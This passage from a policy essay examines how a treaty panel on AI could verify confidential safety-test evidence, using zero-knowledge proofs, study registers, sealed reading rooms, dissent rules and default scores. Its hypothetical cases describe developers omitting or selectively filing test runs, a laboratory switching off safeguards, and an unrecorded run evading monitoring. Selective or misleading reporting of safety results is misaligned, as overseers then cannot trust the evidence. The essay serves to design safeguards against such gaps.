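A zero-knowledge proof lets one side convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. It relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker's key. A developer could file a hash of its model's weights and later prove that the model with that hash gave specific answers to specific questions. The panel would check the proof without seeing the weights.

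The proof rules out a false report of that model's answers. It does not show that the questions were good or that the developer uses that model. The developer must itself run the model to make the proof, so it normally sees the questions, unlike in the sealed area.

Calculating the proof takes far more computation than running the model. "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" (2024) reported that one run of a model with 13 billion weights could be proved in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes a run, proving one short answer to each of 40 questions would take ten hours, and the largest current models are much bigger. Proving the behaviour of an agent whose transcript runs to millions of tokens, like those in the Hugging Face attack, is far from feasible at that speed.

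Proofs about training are even harder. Kaizen, another 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. Training a large language model takes many thousands of steps, each requiring far more computation. Zero-knowledge proofs may become practical for narrow claims about small models, such as filters that block dangerous requests, well before they can cover a flagship model.

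### Tests that nobody recorded

Suppose the developer in the March example had really run 52 tests, with the 12 worst on an ordinary machine, and left those 12 out of the file. The hash would still match in June. Secure hardware could have run the other 40 tests, remote attestation could have confirmed the program each time, and a zero-knowledge proof could have verified every answer. None of these methods would show the panel that the 12 omitted tests existed.

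To notice a missing test, the panel needs a second record that the developer did not prepare for the panel. METR had one at OpenAI, because the agents' messages existed separately from their transcripts. If 20 messages in a random sample of 100 had lacked a matching transcript, METR would have known that many transcripts were missing. Mie and Rudén found the missing pesticide studies in a similar way, by comparing European dossiers with American ones.

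For ordinary safety tests, the second record might be the log of jobs run on the company's computers or the bill for that computing. Someone would have to read it on site, and a short test might be hard to distinguish from routine work. Employees are another source. A researcher who ran one of the 12 tests could mention it to an evaluator, but under the terms of the OpenAI pilot, Apollo would have to involve the company before discussing it with anyone not on the approved list.

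## How a treaty panel on AI could receive confidential evidence

No treaty obliges an AI developer to show its test results to an international panel. The UN's scientific panel on AI produced its first report in July 2026 for a Geneva meeting of all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), but the panel still has no procedure for receiving company files. The OPCW published a report in March 2026 on how AI could help people design chemical weapons. It cannot make a company hand over its evaluations, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*. Governments would have to write new rules before a panel could read such evidence, and researchers have published several proposals.

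### What the proposals say about secrets

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop companies from building AI that surpasses people at every mental task. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A new technical body would test permitted models at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. The body could give the parties a summary of the results, but a party would not get access to a model it had not trained unless the owner agreed. The head of the body could release details if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

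Another clause removes much of that protection by requiring the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that each can make its own checks. A French developer's test results would reach two governments whose companies compete with it, while France might get only a summary. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information because they consider a race to build such AI far more dangerous. A government that rates the danger lower would not think the risk of leaks worth taking.

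Other proposals try to check compliance without handing over the secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the conflict between proving compliance and staying secure the central political challenge for some agreements. It suggests, among other options, a data centre that rival states have inspected together, where agreed programs would examine private data and release only the answers. The attraction, according to an article in Lawfare, is that programmers can write code that keeps and transmits nothing beyond the agreed result, whereas a human inspector remembers what he has seen.

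*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that governments have historically worried more about leaks that threaten their security than about leaks of trade secrets. It describes six separate ways to check compliance, from features built into chips to staff interviews, and warns that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that physical inspection can often replace technology that does not yet exist, although inspection also exposes secrets to the people who carry it out. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, treats human oversight and technical proof as complementary.

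Several proposals rely on inspectors. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes a new inspectorate, modelled on the OPCW, that would mainly monitor power use, chip exports and similar data and visit sites when something looked wrong. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that national AI safety institutes set a computing threshold above which developers must undergo audits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest data centres, citing American drug companies' opposition to the biological weapons protocol over trade secrets.

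For private audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) borrows the "clean team" from company mergers, a group that may read confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes that companies resist giving auditors access to their models partly to protect trade secrets, and suggests that more data or computing power could make some important audits possible without that access.

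Some researchers reject this approach. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that the problems of verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution. It finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It suggests reconsidering an international monopoly, which would need less invasive monitoring. This objection matters more for a ban on development than for a panel that reads test results. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that anyone can download and modify many advanced models. A panel with full access to a developer's files would not learn how other people had modified the developer's published model.

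Governments are starting with more limited exchanges of information. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their main AI data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do. Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours sharing methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens. After their September 2026 summit, the two countries apparently agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that companies in neither country currently supply the information such a channel would need. The Slovenian version, Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, adds that many of China's best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models or logs.

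### An invented case with four scores

Suppose a treaty lets a company release a model only if it scores below 20% on a 200-question test of dangerous biology. A developer files one result of 24 correct answers (12%).

The treaty also has a study register, which lists four runs of the test. The developer and the outside laboratory that runs the test must each enter every run before it starts, as with pesticide studies in the EU. The laboratory then adds the score, which the EU register does not require, and a hash of the full results so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.

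| Run | Date | Score | Did the developer file it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | 14% | No |
| 2 | 12 March | 27% | No |
| 3 | 20 March | 19% | No |
| 4 | 2 April | 12% | Yes |

The average is 18%, below the threshold. Luck is unlikely to explain the spread, because a model that answers 18% of such questions correctly would score 27% or more on a 200-question test less than 1% of the time. The laboratory must have changed something between runs. The panel asks for the three missing files, and the developer offers them on condition that they stay secret.

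### What the developer may not mark as secret

The panel could list items that nobody may mark as confidential, as the Stockholm code does. For an AI test, the list could include the date of each run, the version of the model, the number of attempts per question, the tools the model could use, whether its safeguards were on, and the score. The developer could ask for the transcripts and training methods to be kept secret, and the treaty body would also keep the test questions secret.

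The Stockholm Convention has a broader rule that health and safety information is never confidential. That rule would be unsafe for an AI panel, because the best evidence that a model is dangerous may be a transcript containing working instructions for making a pathogen.

Keeping the scores confidential would hide the fact that matters most to the other parties. Even a score could help a thief decide which model to steal, but that risk is small because anyone can already see which companies build the most capable models.

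### How the developer justifies the label

An AI panel could require verifiable reasons for confidentiality and a public version of the file, as EFSA does. It could also use two labels, "commercial" and "dangerous". The developer has to keep commercial secrets from its rivals, but the panel should keep dangerous passages from almost everyone, including most of its own members. In the invented case, the developer marks the design of a search tool as commercial and the transcripts as dangerous. Two biologists on the panel read a random sample of the transcripts to check whether they are dangerous.

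EFSA normally has ten weeks to rule on a confidentiality request, which would be too long for an AI panel. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so waiting ten weeks to read a transcript could use up more than a third of a cycle. The panel should instead treat the whole file as secret from the first day, start reading, and decide which parts should stay secret in the meantime.

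Under the Stockholm code, a submitter that dislikes the outcome may withdraw its file. The developer could keep this right to withdraw, because the register would still show the score of 27% after a withdrawal.

### Who reads the file, and where

The panel could adopt the OPCW's need-to-know rule but allow more than the three readers that the EU's scientific panel on AI normally permits. Suppose it appoints six: the two biologists, three professional model testers and a statistician. They would read in a locked room on computers with no outside connection, as the lawyers did in the Airbus and Boeing disputes. Four runs of 200 questions produce 800 transcripts, which the six could finish in seven working days if each read 20 a day.

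The readers find that in run 2 the laboratory had given the model the search tool and switched off its safeguards. In run 4 it had left the safeguards on and counted every refusal as a wrong answer. The 12% therefore describes the product the public would use, while the 27% describes what a thief could get from a stolen copy. Both figures are accurate, so the decision depends on which one the treaty's limit applies to. Negotiators would have to settle that beforehand, and Baker and colleagues warn that confirming a score is below a limit does not show that the limit addresses the danger.

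Finding six suitable people to read the confidential evidence would be hard. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so many qualified people have worked for one of them or hope to. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Barring readers from joining a rival developer for a year could cost a reader at least $370,000 in lost pay, and the treaty body would probably have to compensate them.

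The developer's home government may also classify the transcripts and forbid the company to send them abroad. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access, a state that refuses one way of showing compliance must offer another. The government could let the panel read the file on its territory, as some countries did with greenhouse gas data. It could also allow an agreed program to examine the transcripts in the kind of jointly inspected data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. The program could confirm that run 2 scored 27%, but it would not explain why unless its programmers had included questions about safeguards and search tools.

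### Equal access for other parties' experts

The six readers come from at most six countries. WTO panels let each side's approved advisers read the other's confidential information, which works for two governments but not for 180. The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission is a better model because each of five world regions supplies the same number of members. If each region chose two experts for the AI panel's cases, ten more people could read the developer's file, in the same room and for the same number of days as the first six, and send the developer written questions. Any government with a doubt could ask its region's experts whether the file resolved it.

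The ten regional experts would make a leak of dangerous biological information more likely. A fair limit would allow only the biologists among the panel members and the regional experts to open passages containing that information.

Nationality would cause more trouble. The United States may not want an expert nominated by China to read an American company's file, and China is just as likely to object to an American nominee reading a Chinese company's file. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes any talks between the two countries on AI safety as vulnerable to concerns over intent, access and security. Scher and colleagues would require both the inspected state and the state requesting an inspection to approve each inspector. An unlimited veto of this kind over the regional experts would let the developer's government reject everyone competent. The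 treaty could instead allow it to reject two of the ten, and the regions concerned would then choose replacements.

### What the public summary must contain

The panel should write the non-confidential summary itself. It would give all four scores and the conditions of each run, state that the model exceeded the threshold with its safeguards off, and describe the kinds of material the panel withheld. It would also follow METR's practice of marking each conclusion that depends on evidence readers cannot see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly advises a company's own auditors to offer only limited assurance if they cannot get technical access, and to explain how the gaps affect their conclusions.

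METR's assessment of Anthropic was hard to check because the company could remove the most informative evidence. The treaty panel could instead use the European Commission's procedure, which gives the company a week to object to a disclosure, after which officials decide whether to make it. Publishing a dangerous passage can't be undone, so the panel's biologists should approve the text before publication.

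The summary would also need an expiry date. If the developer updates the model in June, the results from March and April no longer describe the product on sale. A new version would need a new entry in the register and a new test.

### How a reader records disagreement

Suppose one of the six readers thinks the 27% score is inflated because the search tool had found some of the test questions online. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspector attach a differing observation to the confidential report, and the panel could allow the same. She would write her objection in the sealed file, and the other five would answer it there. The public summary would state that one reader considered the score too high and the others disagreed, and give each side's reasons in general terms. The dispute over Douma is a reason to extend this right to people who worked on the evidence but left before the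 report was finished.

A government might pressure its own national on the panel to dissent or to keep quiet. The summary should therefore give the number of dissenters and their reasons, but not their names or countries. Colleagues may still guess who they are because the field is so small.

Someone also has to be able to repeat the test. A chemist can analyse a stored sample years later, but a developer may shut down a model within months, as OpenAI did with the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, before METR could question it. The treaty should require the developer to keep a working copy of the tested version until the panel has settled any dissent.

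### If the developer refuses to hand over the runs

If a developer refused to hand over confidential files, the panel would first ask whether it was free to disclose them. If a secrecy law prevented disclosure, the panel could infer little from the refusal about what the files contain. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a breach of procedure.

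Kyoto's reviewers had a simpler remedy when a country withheld data. They used a default figure that worked against that country. The AI panel could likewise use the highest registered score, 27%, until the developer opened the files. Governments would keep the model off the market until then, and nobody would have to accuse the company of lying. A developer with an innocent explanation, such as leaked questions, would have a strong reason to show the evidence. But the climate reviewers had a table of standard emission factors, whereas the AI panel would have no standard value to use if the laboratory had not entered the score.

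Keeping the model off the market would not hurt a developer that only wanted to use it internally, so in that case the panel would need inspectors. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state must admit them within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council has approved the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own companies.

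Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that governments have tended not to demand such inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron, and want unusual patterns of computer use to trigger them automatically. A register with four entries and a file with one run could be another trigger. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar power to start a special inspection when it judges its information insufficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes search warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. A government that regarded its leading developer as a strategic asset might still refuse all of these.

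The procedure would also miss a fifth run that neither the developer nor the laboratory had recorded. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for activities that use thousands of chips over several months, and a run of 200 questions uses a tiny fraction of that computing power. The panel would probably depend on an employee to report the run. Scher and colleagues would void any contract that stopped employees from reporting violations, and would offer whistleblowers asylum.

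### Objections to an AI panel

Companies might stop submitting evidence. This would hurt an AI panel more than a pesticide panel, because if one of five leading developers withdrew, the panel might lose the year's most important file. Monsanto kept submitting studies after Congress weakened protection for its data in 1978, but it needed registrations to sell its pesticides. AI developers would have the same incentive only if national laws made sales depend on filing, and American federal law does not currently require them even to report safety incidents. Developers have voluntarily given METR and Apollo access, which shows that they will open some files to outsiders, on terms the companies largely control.

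A panel member might also pass secrets to a rival company or a government. Logs, supervised rooms and limits on later employment would make leaks to companies less likely. They would do much less to stop an intelligence service from putting pressure on a panel member who is its own citizen, and a stolen training method could help a rival state's armed forces as well as its companies. The best defence is to collect little information. To judge the biology test, the panel needs transcripts and test settings, but not the model's weights or details of its training. If the panel had to explain why a model had suddenly become more capable, however, it would probably need those details.

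Poorer parties may lack people who can use the access. Some experts are available. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all nominated members to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although those members comment on a report and do not examine company files. Money is a greater obstacle. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main American agency for testing AI at $15 million, enough for 30 engineers at $500,000 each, and that of its British counterpart at almost $90 million. Most governments could not afford even the smaller agency. The treaty body could pay and train regional experts, but a government would still depend on an expert from a neighbouring country that might have different interests.

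The hardest objection concerns binding amendments. Suppose the sealed transcripts convince the panel that the limit should be 15% instead of 20%. Every party would have to accept a new rule based on evidence that at most sixteen people had read. Scher and colleagues' draft has this problem, because the test results would inform changes to its thresholds while most parties might receive only a summary. Its Executive Council could also adopt amendments by consensus, without a vote of the other parties.

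The Stockholm Convention partly avoids the problem. Its committee may read confidential evidence on costs and alternatives, but the evidence that a chemical is dangerous is public. A treaty panel on AI could not follow this model, because the evidence of danger must itself stay confidential.

Sealed evidence could fairly decide the hypothetical developer's case, because the developer has the whole file and can contest the panel's interpretation. But a rule for every party should rest on evidence that every party can check. The panel could repeat the test on publicly downloadable models and publish the scores, or combine results from enough developers to hide each one's figures. If the danger seemed urgent, the parties could adopt the 15% limit for six months and let it lapse unless the panel produced evidence they could examine.
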